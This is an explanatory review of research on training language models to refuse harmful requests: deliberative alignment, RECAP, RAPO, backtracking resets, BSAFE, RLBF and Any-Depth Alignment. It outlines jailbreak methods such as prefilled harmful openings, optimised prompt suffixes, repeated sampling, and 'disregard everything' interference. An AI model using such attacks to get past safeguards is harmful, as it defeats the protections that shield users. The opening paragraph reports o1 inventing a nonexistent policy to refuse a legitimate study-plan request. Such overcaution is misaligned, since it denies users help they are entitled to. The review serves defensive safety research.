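A model that reasons about a policy may also recall a rule that doesn't exist. In one case, o1 refused to help with a study plan for a university application. In its trace, it recalled that universities warn applicants against cheating with AI and decided that an application essay fell under such a ban. OpenAI ran an automated monitor on 102,443 responses to synthetic prompts and flagged 91 in which the model had invented a policy and withheld information because of it. That is fewer than one in a thousand, though the rate in real conversations could differ.

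Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, raised a different doubt in *On Deliberative Alignment*. Mowshowitz thought the method worked well against known attacks, most of which a model could recognise by examining the message and inferring what the user wanted. But Mowshowitz argued that attackers had designed these for models that didn't deliberate, and that new attacks would target the reasoning itself. Mowshowitz also objected that a model trained to follow a manual can only be as good as the manual.

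OpenAI has kept to the general approach. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) repeats almost word for word the company's 2024 statement that reasoning allows its models to follow the policies it sets. The card reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 while refusing fewer harmless ones. The tests partly address Mowshowitz's point about new attacks. In some of them, attacking models that differed from those used in training read Astra's answers and changed their strategy over several turns. Astra resisted these attackers better than earlier models did. However, OpenAI credits much of this improvement to new robustness training, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of deliberation alone.

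The card also shows that whether the model should refuse a message can depend heavily on context. OpenAI tests Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which a harmful purpose typically becomes clear only when the messages are read together. It has trained the model to refuse more readily when the service has flagged a user as high-risk, and to apply stricter limits for users under 18. All of this context is available before the trace starts, but the model has to combine it, and supporters of deliberation expect it to do that better by reasoning in writing.

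### Repeating the method with open models

Researchers outside OpenAI have rebuilt the procedure with models they can download. *STAR-1* (2025) uses eight harm categories and a policy for each, based on the published usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. GPT-4o sorts the requests into categories, and DeepSeek-R1 writes the traces after being given the matching policy. The method is named for its thousand training examples, which came from 41,000 combinations of request, category and policy.

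Pathmanathan and Huang used the larger collection to test how well the lesson transfers. They fine-tuned six chat models of up to 14 billion parameters on traces from seven reasoning models, the teachers. A safer teacher didn't reliably produce a safer student. Weak teachers also harmed general performance. When the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, its scores on general tests fell by 48% to 57%.

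More importantly, the student models were inconsistent. Pathmanathan and Huang generated eight responses to each harmful prompt. For many of the prompts on which a student had failed in a single attempt, more than half of the eight responses were safe. These models had learned to reason about safety, but chance variation in the trace still affected the outcome. If a model refuses a request 80% of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker who asks eight times has an 83% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

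Pathmanathan and Huang also compared the student's activations before and after safety training at the last token of each response, and found them more alike when the response was unsafe. They then kept whichever of the eight responses showed the greatest difference, which lowered the attack success rate by 28% to 35% on average, depending on the test. This method also lowered mathematics scores by 8% and general knowledge scores by 11%, and it requires eight full responses to every request. Choosing the response in which the model was most certain raised the attack success rate by 46% to 87%, so confidence in a trace is evidently no sign that it reached the right decision.

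The students in this study were chat models that had to learn reasoning and safety from someone else's traces, whereas OpenAI trained a strong reasoning model on its own traces. The inconsistency may be smaller in OpenAI's case, but refusing at a fixed point before the trace would largely avoid it.

*Deliberative alignment* relies on written rules, which don't cover every case. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) introduces CADA, which uses reinforcement learning on traces in which the model works through example cases it generated. CADA made models safer and reduced over-refusal on XSTest. The results suggest that varied cases generalise better than a fixed list of rules.

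### RECAP: training on bad beginnings

Deliberative alignment trains a model on good traces. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a trace starts badly. They had other models continue from the first 200 words of traces by a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, the least safe in their comparison. On the StrongReject benchmark, the share of safe responses fell from 72.2% to 35.1% for the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 95.2% to 76.7% for Qwen3-4B.

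Peng and colleagues blame the usual way of applying reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for a good final response. The model normally reaches that response from a sensible opening it wrote itself, so it gets little practice at recovering from a bad opening. Qi and colleagues had identified the same gap in chat models. RECAP (Robust Safety Alignment via Counter-Aligned Prefilling) fills this gap by supplying bad openings during training.

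During training, Peng and colleagues prefill the trace for about half of the safety-related prompts with 500 words of reasoning that lead towards the wrong response. For harmful requests, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with weak safety training generates reasoning that leads towards compliance. For harmless requests, a copy of that model that Peng and colleagues fine-tuned on safety data generates reasoning that leads towards refusal. The model in training then finishes the trace and writes a response. It receives a low reward if it follows the inserted reasoning to a harmful answer or a needless refusal, and a high reward only if it overrides that reasoning, which appears to be its own.

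The training algorithm, DAPO, lets the model try each prompt several times and compares the attempts:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

R_i is the reward for attempt i, and A_i determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the tokens in it. Suppose the model recovers in one of four attempts and earns 1, while the other three earn 0. The successful attempt gets A = 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. The update covers only the tokens after the inserted words, so the model learns to recover from the bad opening without learning to write it. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, their rewards are equal and the algorithm drops the prompt.

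Peng and colleagues trained on 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that models are apt to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems without prefilling. The results for the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model include plain DAPO, which used the same data but no inserted reasoning:

| Test | Original | STAR-1 | DAPO | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject, safe responses | 57.8% | 77.0% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
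| StrongReject with a harmful start to the trace | 45.1% | 59.4% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| WildJailbreak, safe responses | 24.4% | 75.5% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| XSTest, helpfulness on harmless requests | 90.4 | 78.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 |
| MATH500, problems solved | 81.0% | 81.8% | 82.2% | 83.6% |

The comparison with DAPO is the most useful because DAPO is ordinary reinforcement learning that differs from RECAP only in lacking the prefilling. DAPO did nearly as well as RECAP on plainly harmful requests, but it made the model less helpful on XSTest, a loss RECAP avoided. RECAP also did much better on the disguised requests in WildJailbreak. That test involves no prefilling, so what the model learned from inserted reasoning carried over to its own reasoning. With the 14-billion-parameter model, DAPO and RECAP tied on StrongReject at 99.0% and on XSTest at 96.8, and RECAP's advantage was mostly on prefilled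 traces and disguised requests. RECAP didn't make outputs noticeably longer overall.

Varying the inserted text shows why the method works. When Peng and colleagues inserted safe reasoning for harmful requests, the model became less safe than with plain DAPO, because it could earn the reward by continuing the reasoning it was given. Inserting text for every harmful prompt also worked less well than doing so for half of them, since the model got no practice at starting a safe trace itself. Very long insertions, of 700 words, reduced both safety and helpfulness.

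### Does the recovery last?

A model that corrects itself once may give in when someone pushes it back. Peng and colleagues tested this by inserting a harmful start, letting the 8-billion-parameter model finish, telling it to disregard everything so far, and inserting the harmful start again. The figures are safe responses on StrongReject's 313 requests:

| Rounds of interference | DAPO | RECAP |
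|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| 2 | 70.3% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 69.7% | 97.4% |

RECAP failed on about two more requests with each extra round. The model could clearly recover after being misled more than once, though the test ran for only three rounds, and a determined attacker would vary the wording rather than repeat the same kind of interference.

In a harsher test, Peng and colleagues replaced the entire trace with harmful reasoning and made the model go straight to its final response. After RECAP, the 8-billion-parameter model still responded safely to 98.1% of requests and the 14-billion-parameter model to 96.5%, compared with 70.3% and 73.5% after plain DAPO. This result is good for safety, but it complicates the theory because the models had no chance to correct the reasoning and so must have refused in spite of it. This suggests that RECAP works partly by teaching models to make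 a safe decision at the transition from trace to response, whatever the trace contains.

RECAP also helped against prompt-based attacks that Peng and colleagues hadn't used in training. When harmful requests were disguised as programming tasks, 79% to 85% of responses were safe with RECAP, compared with 52% to 63% with DAPO. The remaining 15% to 21% of attacks still succeeded, so a model that can recover from bad reasoning may still fail to recognize a disguised harmful request.

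### RAPO: more safety reasoning for harder requests

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAPO*, argue that models fail on disguised requests because they spend too little of the trace on safety. Their name for the remedy is Risk-Aware Preference Optimization. They start from a simplified mathematical model in which a prompt is an average of one harmful concept, c₀, and k harmless ones that hide it:

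x₀ = (c₀ + c₁ + … + c_k) / (k + 1)

With one harmless concept, the harmful one makes up half of the prompt, and with nine it makes up a tenth. As harmless concepts are added, each judgment in the trace that c₀ is harmful therefore applies to a smaller share of the prompt. Wei and colleagues prove that the number of safety judgments needed for a refusal grows at least in proportion to k. The proof treats the trace as a set of examples the model learns from and assumes that the concepts are entirely unrelated. The concepts in real disguised prompts aren't so neatly separate, so the theorem is best read as an explanation of the idea.

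They also measured how much of each trace Qwen3-1.7B devoted to safety, using harmful requests at three levels of complexity:

| Complexity | Average trace, tokens | Safety share when it refused | Safety share when the attack worked | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 371 | 55.1% | 27.2% | 9% |
| Medium | 712 | 41.9% | 18.7% | 36% |
| High | 1,096 | 24.8% | 6.4% | 58% |

At every level, traces that ended in refusal contained more safety reasoning. But a model already inclined to refuse will write more about safety, so the correlation doesn't show that the extra text caused the refusal. The falling shares also overstate the shortage, because the traces get longer. If refusals were about average length, their safety reasoning grew from roughly 200 tokens at the lowest level to roughly 270 at the highest, and the theorem concerns this amount rather than the share.

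RAPO trains the model in two stages. In the first, the model learns to open every trace with a separate paragraph about safety, which is longer for more complicated requests. The base model writes these paragraphs itself, following special instructions. Wei and colleagues include harmless requests so that the model doesn't learn to reason about safety only when a request looks dangerous. They put the paragraph first partly because a model that detects the danger late may already have written harmful content in its trace.

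The second stage is reinforcement learning with two rewards:

total reward = R(safety paragraph) + G(final response)

For R, a judge model rates the complexity of the request and checks whether the safety paragraph is detailed enough for it. Paragraphs that are too long for a simple request also score worse, since the model could otherwise raise its score just by writing more. G is +1 if the model refuses a harmful request or properly answers a harmless one, and −1 otherwise.

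RAPO's risk levels reflect how hard a request's purpose is to see, not how much damage an answer could do. The lowest level covers any request that states clearly what it wants, however dangerous that is. The middle level covers role-play and hypothetical framing, and the highest covers code, ciphers and tasks with many steps. Matching the reasoning to these levels makes sense, because a blunt request for a weapon needs little thought. However, complicated but innocent requests, such as those from programmers, also get the longer safety paragraph.

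On WildJailbreak, RAPO reduced the attack success rate of a DeepSeek-R1 model from 68.7% to 5.6%. Wei and colleagues report that the model maintained its general performance. RAPO is similar to SAFEPATH, but it rewards an analysis that fits the request instead of supplying a fixed phrase.

### What deliberation has to achieve

These methods work as intended only if the trace can change the outcome. If the model has in effect decided by the first token, the customer is paying for reasoning that only justifies the decision. This is a serious possibility, because Ri and colleagues found that a probe can often predict refusal at that point. Their finding isn't conclusive, because the predictions can be right for most requests and still fail on the ambiguous ones for which deliberation is meant.

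The trace must also change the outcome for the better. Suppose a model's first inclination is wrong for a share e of requests. The trace corrects a share a of those mistakes and overturns a share b of the correct inclinations. The final error rate is

e(1 − a) + (1 − e)b

and it is lower than e only if ea > (1 − e)b. When the first inclination is right half the time, the trace helps as long as it corrects a larger share of the mistakes than it introduces among the correct decisions. When the first inclination is right 90% of the time, a must be more than nine times b. The better a model already recognises harm, the less it can gain from reconsidering and the more it can lose.

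A high b could explain why Chen and colleagues found small DeepSeek models safer with the trace switched off. Deliberative alignment, RECAP and RAPO are all meant to raise a and lower b by training the reasoning. The formula also applies separately to harmful and harmless requests, and a trace that helps with one may hurt with the other. When Peng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with plain DAPO, it became much safer but also less helpful.

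## The case for letting the model reverse itself at any point

Every method so far fails on some disguised requests, whether the model decides before the trace or during it. Supporters of backtracking conclude that no single decision point is reliable, and that a model should be able to notice and undo a mistake wherever it happens. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* that developers can't prevent every harmful answer in advance, because safety training covers few of the endless ways users can phrase requests. For example, attackers have got past GPT-4's safety training by writing in Zulu.

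The hypothesis behind backtracking is that a model can detect harm in text it has already written more easily than it can predict that harm beforehand. For example, the danger in a question about cleaning products may become clear only once the draft answer gives amounts and conditions. Backtracking also requires the model to stop when it detects the harm, instead of continuing the answer.

### Training on recoveries

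The simplest way to teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer is to train it on examples of answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. Ordinary training data contain almost no such text, so Qi and colleagues, who diagnosed shallow safety alignment, built 256 examples. Each combines a harmful request, the opening tokens of a harmful answer, and a refusal that begins where the answer is cut off, even mid-sentence.

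They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to minimise

L = −α · log π(r | x, h_≤k) − (1 − α) · log π(y′ | x′)

The first term rewards the refusal but not the harmful words before it. The second keeps everyday behaviour from drifting by training the model on y′, the chat model's original answer to a harmless instruction x′. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2. They set k to 0 half the time, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise picked a random number from 1 to 100.

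The attack success rates below are for the same 330 harmful instructions as before:

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens prefilled | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling with unusual settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model lost little helpfulness. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on general instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. But the longest prefilled opening was 40 tokens, well within the 100 that the training covered, so the test doesn't show that the model could recover at any depth. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the training, and the user still receives the harmful opening before the refusal.

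### Deleting the answer and starting again

Zhang and colleagues added a reset token to the model's vocabulary. When the model generates it, the software returns only the text that follows. The earlier text stays in the model's context, where it can help the model write a safer second attempt. They assume at most one reset per response, which lets them teach the behaviour with standard training methods.

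"Backtracking Improves Generation Safety" trained base versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B in two stages, using prompts that each had a safe and an unsafe response. To choose where the model should reset, meaning discard its partial response and start over, the researchers cut the unsafe response at random points until Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, judged the text before the cut unsafe. Without this check, some cuts would have come before anything harmful, and the model would have learned to reset needlessly. Using the whole unsafe response would have taught it to reset only after finishing the harmful answer.

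The first stage is fine-tuning, with the loss

L = −log p(reset, y⁺ | x, prefix(y⁻)) − log p(y⁺ | x)

The first term trains the model to reset and answer safely after an unsafe opening, and the second is ordinary training on safe responses. The unsafe opening appears only as context, so training never makes the model more likely to write it.

The second stage is direct preference optimisation on two kinds of pairs, where ≻ means "preferred to":

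prefix(y⁻), reset, y⁺ ≻ y⁻

y⁺ ≻ prefix(y⁺), reset, y⁻

The first kind of pair encourages the model to reset after an unsafe opening, and the second discourages it from resetting after a safe one. The second does this imperfectly because the worse response also ends unsafely. A model can rank the pair correctly by preferring the safe ending, without learning that the reset was unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues mention a version with two safe endings but didn't try it.

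The test used 1,033 harmful prompts, and the models always generated the most probable next token. The comparison models were trained on the same data without resets.

| Model and training | Unsafe responses without resets | Unsafe responses with resets | Responses containing a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, fine-tuning only | 10.6% | 9.0% | 2.4% |
| Gemma, with preference training | 10.8% | 6.1% | 60.6% |
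| Llama, fine-tuning only | 5.3% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama, with preference training | 5.2% | 1.5% | 49.9% |

With both stages, Llama's unsafe responses fell from about 54 to about 15. (The paper's abstract gives the starting rate as 6.1%, but the results table gives 5.2%.) On a general test of helpfulness, Llama's score rose from 6.68 to 7.12 out of 10, while Gemma's fell from 5.20 to 4.96.

Fine-tuning alone barely helped because the models rarely used the reset token. Llama reset about two of its 1,033 responses, although around 50 were unsafe. But it had learned how to reset. When Zhang and colleagues prefilled its response with an agreeable opening, the same fine-tuned model reset 66.7% of the time, and the attack success rate was 25.2%, compared with 85.6% without resets. The model likely reset so rarely without a prefill because fine-tuning showed it a reset after each unsafe opening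 but, unlike preference training, didn't directly compare resetting with continuing.

After preference training, Llama reset half of its responses to harmful prompts. Only one in twenty would have been unsafe without resets, so many of the resets were probably unnecessary. In one case, the model declined to write a tutorial on fake news, reset, and declined again. The models almost never reset on tests unrelated to safety.

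### What a reset costs

A discarded opening takes time to generate and gives the user nothing. On the harmful prompts, resets added about a second to the average wait for the first token the user keeps and reduced usable tokens per second by about 12%. Since half of the responses contained a reset, the delay for those was probably about two seconds.

A developer can make resets rarer by adding a negative bias to the token's score at every position. A bias of −5 divides the odds of a reset by e⁵, or about 148. This lowers a reset probability of 50% to 0.7%, but lowers one of 99.9% only to 87%, so the model still makes most of the resets that had a very high probability. With this bias, Llama stayed about as safe and most of the delay disappeared. A bias of −20 doubled its rate of unsafe responses. On everyday prompts, the delay was small even without a bias.

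A service that streams its answers faces another drawback besides the extra second. The model may reset a response at any point before it is complete, so the service must either make every user wait for the full answer, even when no reset is needed, or risk showing a harmful opening that a reset can't make the user forget. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, make the same point about public messages, which readers may remember after the sender deletes them.

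The method also depends on who controls the software. Zhang and colleagues assume that an attacker can't put the reset token in a prompt or change the score the model gives it. Someone running an open-weight model can block the token, or read the text that the software would have discarded.

### Resets under attack

Zhang and colleagues also attacked the models after preference training. The percentages are attack success rates:

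| Attack | Gemma | Gemma with resets | Llama | Llama with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled agreeable opening | 50.4% | 11.6% | 85.0% | 2.6% |
| Optimised text added to the prompt | 77.0% | 32.0% | 62.5% | 16.5% |
| The same, optimised to prevent resets too | 82.0% | 27.5% | 73.0% | 21.0% |
| Long prompts in the style of handwritten attacks | 82.0% | 60.0% | 84.0% | 37.0% |

The third attack was designed to defeat resets, but it did only slightly better than the second against Llama and slightly worse against Gemma. To succeed, it has to keep the probability of a reset low at every token of a harmful answer, because a single reset is enough to stop the answer.

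The long prompts worked best, and some succeeded against Llama even after it had reset. Llama reset 84.5% of its responses to these prompts, so at most 15.5% of the attacks could have succeeded without a reset. But 37% succeeded, so at least 21.5% did so after a reset. Recognising the harm wasn't enough, because the attacker's prompt was still there when the model tried again. Zhang and colleagues note that a provider could return a fixed refusal after any reset. That would have blocked the harmful second attempts, but harmless users would lose their answer whenever the model reset needlessly.

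Resets also help when an attacker keeps trying the same prompt. In ten attempts per prompt with ordinary random sampling, the Llama model produced at least one unsafe response for 66% of the prompts when it had no resets, and for 16% when it did. Zhang and colleagues call this encouraging but still far from the safety that users expect.

### Editing one passage

Starting over makes sense when the request is harmful, but it is wasteful when a long and useful answer contains one bad sentence, such as an offensive comment in pages of working code. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to edit only the bad part. After writing it, the model generates a backtrack token, copies out the offending passage, generates a replace token, writes a better version and continues. Each safety policy can have its own pair of tokens, so a medical researcher could switch off the rule against medical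 information and keep the others.

Sel and colleagues used Gemma2-27B to generate 128,000 questions with answers that begin well, turn harmful and include a correction. They then tested versions of Gemma2-9B on 100 answers that started helpfully and turned toxic partway through. The ordinary chat model continued the harmful text in 52% of cases, a model trained with Qi and colleagues' recovery method in 45%, and one trained with Sel and colleagues' own method, BSAFE, in 9%. The test closely resembles BSAFE's training data, which gives BSAFE an advantage. Prefilling was the only attack tested.

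The method also had a drawback that Sel and colleagues' first tests missed. Gemma2-9B solved as many mathematics problems after BSAFE training as before. But *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) later compared answers in ordinary conversations, and a judge model preferred the standard model's answers to those of a BSAFE-trained model 71.8% of the time. The researchers attribute this to generic, lower-quality answers in the training data.

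Their new method, RLBF, fixes the data by inserting a harmful passage into a good answer from the model it is about to train. The correct place to cut and the correct continuation are then known exactly, and the judge's preference returns to nearly even, at 49.4% to 50.6%. The new command is also shorter, saving about 73 tokens per correction, because the model gives the type of violation and the number of tokens to remove instead of copying out the harmful passage. Software then deletes the passage from the output.

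After fine-tuning on these examples, the model practises on its own output. A second model, the critic, looks for violations and determines the reward:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe answer without backtracking | +1 |
| Writes something harmful and leaves it | −1 |
| Removes a passage that was harmless | −0.5 |
| Removes a harmful passage and continues well | +1 |
| Removes a harmful passage but continues badly | −0.2 |

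Suppose the latest passage is harmful with probability p, the rest of the answer is safe, and the model always writes a good continuation after backtracking. Under the table's rewards, backtracking then earns p − 0.5(1 − p) on average, and carrying on earns (1 − p) − p. Backtracking is better when p exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. A developer more worried about over-refusal could raise this threshold by increasing the penalty for needless backtracking. The table also gives a corrected mistake the same reward as a clean answer, so it does little to discourage harmful text that the model can reliably remove.

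RLBF cut the attack success rate on harmful requests from real chat logs to between 1% and 2% across five Gemma and Llama models. The rate was 24% to 28% for the ordinary chat models and 14% to 17% after fine-tuning on the new data. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests didn't change. With a critic that was 82% accurate instead of 98%, the attack success rate rose only to between 2% and 4%.

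Sel and colleagues also blocked the backtracking tokens in a trained model. Attacks then succeeded 18% of the time, up from 1%, so the model depends on correcting itself rather than on having learned to avoid harm. When they blocked backtracking only in the middle of a response, the rate was 7%. Most of the benefit therefore came from corrections elsewhere, probably near the start, although being able to reverse later clearly helped too.

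If the model edits a passage instead of withdrawing the whole answer, the software has to hold back only as many tokens as the model might delete. At 50 tokens per second, a 100-token buffer delays the stream by two seconds. But if the model deletes the last 150 tokens, the user has already seen the first 50 of them.

### Asking again in the middle of an answer

The methods described so far require further training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) instead uses what safety training has already taught chat models, which is to refuse harmful requests right after the assistant header, the fixed tokens that open the assistant's turn. If the software inserts the header again in the middle of a harmful answer, the model often refuses there too.

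One version of the method, called rethinking, pauses the answer at regular intervals, inserts the header on a separate branch and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software stops the answer and returns the refusal. Otherwise it discards the branch and continues the answer. The other version applies a linear probe to the activations at the inserted header, without generating extra text, and stops the answer if the probe detects harm.

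The probe gives direct evidence that harm becomes easier to recognise as text accumulates. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped immediately after the prompt. As the answer grew, they separated increasingly clearly at an inserted header, but not at the last ordinary token. The model therefore seems to hold the information without making it available where it predicts the next word.

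Zhang and colleagues then prefilled much longer harmful answers than Qi and colleagues had. With 500 tokens in place, Gemma-2-9B refused as follows, depending on the set of requests:

| Method | Refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|
| None | 0% to 1.3% |
| Recovery training | 47.0% to 61.3% |
| Inserted header, rethinking | 79.2% to 93.6% |
| Inserted header, probe | 99.7% to 100% |

Recovery training moved the point of failure deeper but didn't remove it. It was also fragile, since fifty steps of ordinary, harmless fine-tuning cut the model's refusal rate from 90% to 10% when 100 tokens were prefilled. How well rethinking works depends on how well the developer aligned the model. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time with 100 prefilled tokens, but rethinking raised that to over 95% even with 500. It helped a small DeepSeek-R1 model less, though the probe still worked on that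 model.

The probe's near-perfect results may partly come from detecting one model's writing style. According to the paper's appendix, the probe's harmful training examples came from a GPT model that Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned to misbehave, and the same kind of model wrote the prefilled answers in the test. But the probe also cut the success rate of four prompt-based attacks on Gemma from over 50% to about 2%. Gemma itself wrote the harmful text in those attacks, so style can't be the whole explanation.

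Checking often also gives the software more chances to stop a harmless answer. With a check every 25 tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens gets 40 checks. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the software would stop about 4% of harmless answers of that length. On XSTest, the probe wrongly flagged 0.4% of the harmless prompts, and rethinking wrongly flagged 6.2%. These figures appear to count only what the checks flag, and Gemma alone refused 14.0%.

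Each probe check takes about 25 milliseconds, however long the answer is. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some harmful tokens may still reach the user between checks.

### Recovering inside a long trace

Most of this evidence comes from chat models that answer without reasoning first. *Any-Depth Alignment* included two reasoning models, but it inserted harmful answers, not harmful reasoning. A reasoning model might find it easier to reverse itself, since it has room to reconsider, or harder, since thousands of tokens may already lead toward a harmful answer.

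*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) trained three reasoning models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to recover from their own unsafe traces. During training, a streaming classifier labeled each token of a trace. When it found two unsafe tokens in a row, the trace was cut at the first one and the beginning was stored. The model later had to continue from that beginning. It received a reward of 1 for a safe response to a harmful request or a helpful response to a harmless one, and 0 otherwise.

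Unlike RECAP, which uses a fixed set of other models' bad reasoning, Self-ReSET keeps replacing old examples with new ones, so the model practises on the mistakes it currently makes. The results for Qwen3-8B again include plain DAPO:

| Test | Original | DAPO | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, safe responses | 56.0% | 82.8% | 80.2% | 95.1% |
| Fortress (adversarial requests), safe responses | 48.9% | 62.7% | 62.5% | 77.2% |
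| XSTest, harmless requests answered | 98.8% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 96.4% |
| 2024 mathematics competition, problems solved | 60.0% | 60.0% | 62.1% | 62.3% |

RECAP gave Qwen3-8B no advantage over DAPO here, which suggests that other models' mistakes are less useful to a model that reasons well. RECAP and Self-ReSET were closer on the Llama-based DeepSeek model, with 93.0% safe responses on WildJailbreak for RECAP and 94.6% for Self-ReSET.

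With Self-ReSET, the model writes its change of mind into the trace without deleting anything. If the service hides the trace, the user never sees the part that went wrong, so hidden reasoning is the easiest place for a model to reverse itself.

Recovery still depends on the model detecting that something is wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested the two DeepSeek models on traces in which an attacker had worked the harmful purpose gradually into ordinary-looking steps. The untrained models never responded safely. With RECAP, the two models did so in 2% and 10.5% of cases, and Self-ReSET improved on both, with 23.5% and 37%. But most of the attacks still succeeded. This is a problem for the whole view because, although harm may be easier to recognise once text exists, an attacker can also shape that text.

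### Undoing text and undoing actions

Agents are models that use tools to do things such as edit files, send messages or make payments. Here a late refusal may be useless even if it is correct. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, distinguish the agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the world, which it can restore only in part. They sort actions into four classes:

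| Class | Example | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Reading a file | Nothing, because nothing changed |
| Reversible | Creating a file | Deleting it |
| Compensable | Sending an email | Sending a correction, which leaves the first email read |
| Irreversible | A settled payment | No acceptable remedy exists |

Zhai and colleagues point out that improving the model cannot reduce the losses from the last two classes, because the action itself causes them. Developers can reduce these losses only by changing the tools or by making the agent take irreversible steps later.

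Even actions that look reversible may not be. Waghmare and Sufi list three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the agent must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. In their experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file also erased edits that others had made since. In a draft classification of 536 tools that agents use, they put 115 in the least recoverable class. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, but 67 of the other 73 put the tool in a less recoverable class.

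Developers have started to build backtracking for agents. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns an agent's context and environment together to an earlier checkpoint and keeps information from the failed attempt. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a tool for going back when its approach isn't working, along with a lesson about what went wrong. Both are meant for agents that get stuck on long tasks, and neither can undo a payment or message once it has left the environment the software controls.

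An agent can decide against an irreversible action at any point until it acts. *Any-Depth Alignment* proposes inserting the assistant header just before a tool runs, so that the model reassesses the whole task while it can still decline. The model can then consider everything it has planned and learned, which it couldn't do in a check before the trace.

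## The case for judging the output as it appears

A harmful answer does damage only if it reaches someone, so supporters of judging the output care more about what the answer contains than about what the user meant or what the model considered in its trace. They also argue that the model can't tell whether some requests, such as the question about cleaning products, are harmful until it starts to form an answer.

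Developers judge the output in two ways. OpenAI trains its models on the safety and usefulness of their final responses. Anthropic adds a separate monitor that reads each answer as the model writes it and can cut it off. A company can do both. OpenAI describes its safeguards as layers of trained refusals, safety classifiers outside the model, and later detection of misuse.

### Rewarding the safest useful answer

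OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) starts from a question about igniting fireworks. The person asking might be preparing a Fourth of July display, doing a school project or building a bomb. The paper compares how OpenAI's o3 responded to two versions of such a question. Both asked for the same technical details, but one sounded slightly more suspicious. o3 refused that one and answered the other in full. A bomb-maker could have used the details in either case, so o3's decision depended on phrasing that any user could change.

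Yuan and colleagues criticize training that teaches a model either to comply fully or to refuse. For a field such as virology, this means policy writers must either turn away students and researchers or risk a dangerously detailed answer. Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, instead teaches the model to give as much help as the policy allows.

The method builds on deliberative alignment. In the fine-tuning stage, the model still learns from traces that discuss the policy, but it now chooses among three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, or a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives. The larger change comes in reinforcement learning, where the reward is

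r = h × s

The safety score s is 1 for a response that follows the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and something in between for a minor or borderline one. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. A response can earn it directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering safe alternatives and a clear explanation. Here is how the reward might work for the cleaning-products question, with invented scores:

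| Answer | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed procedure | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Warning that includes some quantities | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Clear warning with the reasons for it | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Because the reward multiplies the two scores, the procedure earns nothing however useful it is. If OpenAI added the scores instead, the procedure would earn 1.0, almost as much as the bare refusal's 1.1. But multiplication also means that the borderline answer earns more than four times as much as the bare refusal, so when the model can't find an answer that is both safe and useful, the reward may favour a small violation over an unhelpful refusal. This risk depends largely on how high a helpfulness score a good refusal receives.

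OpenAI also changed the test in its policy on illicit behaviour from whether the user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing to whether the response would make the wrongdoing materially easier. For example, a model can now give a broad overview of how car thieves work. The user's intent still counts when it is explicit. If someone announces a plan to blow up a building, the model should withhold even information it would give anyone else.

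The graders that produce h and s read the prompt and the final response, but not the trace. GPT-5 still settles much of its answer while reasoning. For the fireworks question, it used the trace to work out which details to leave out and what to offer instead. Safe-completion training therefore changes what the model decides more than when it decides, because the model no longer has to accept or refuse the whole request but still plans its answer before writing it.

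### How it compares with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. In the controlled pair, both models resembled o4-mini and differed only in their safety training. The other pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each. A reasoning model labeled each prompt benign, malicious or dual-use (of unclear purpose). It also judged whether each response was safe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

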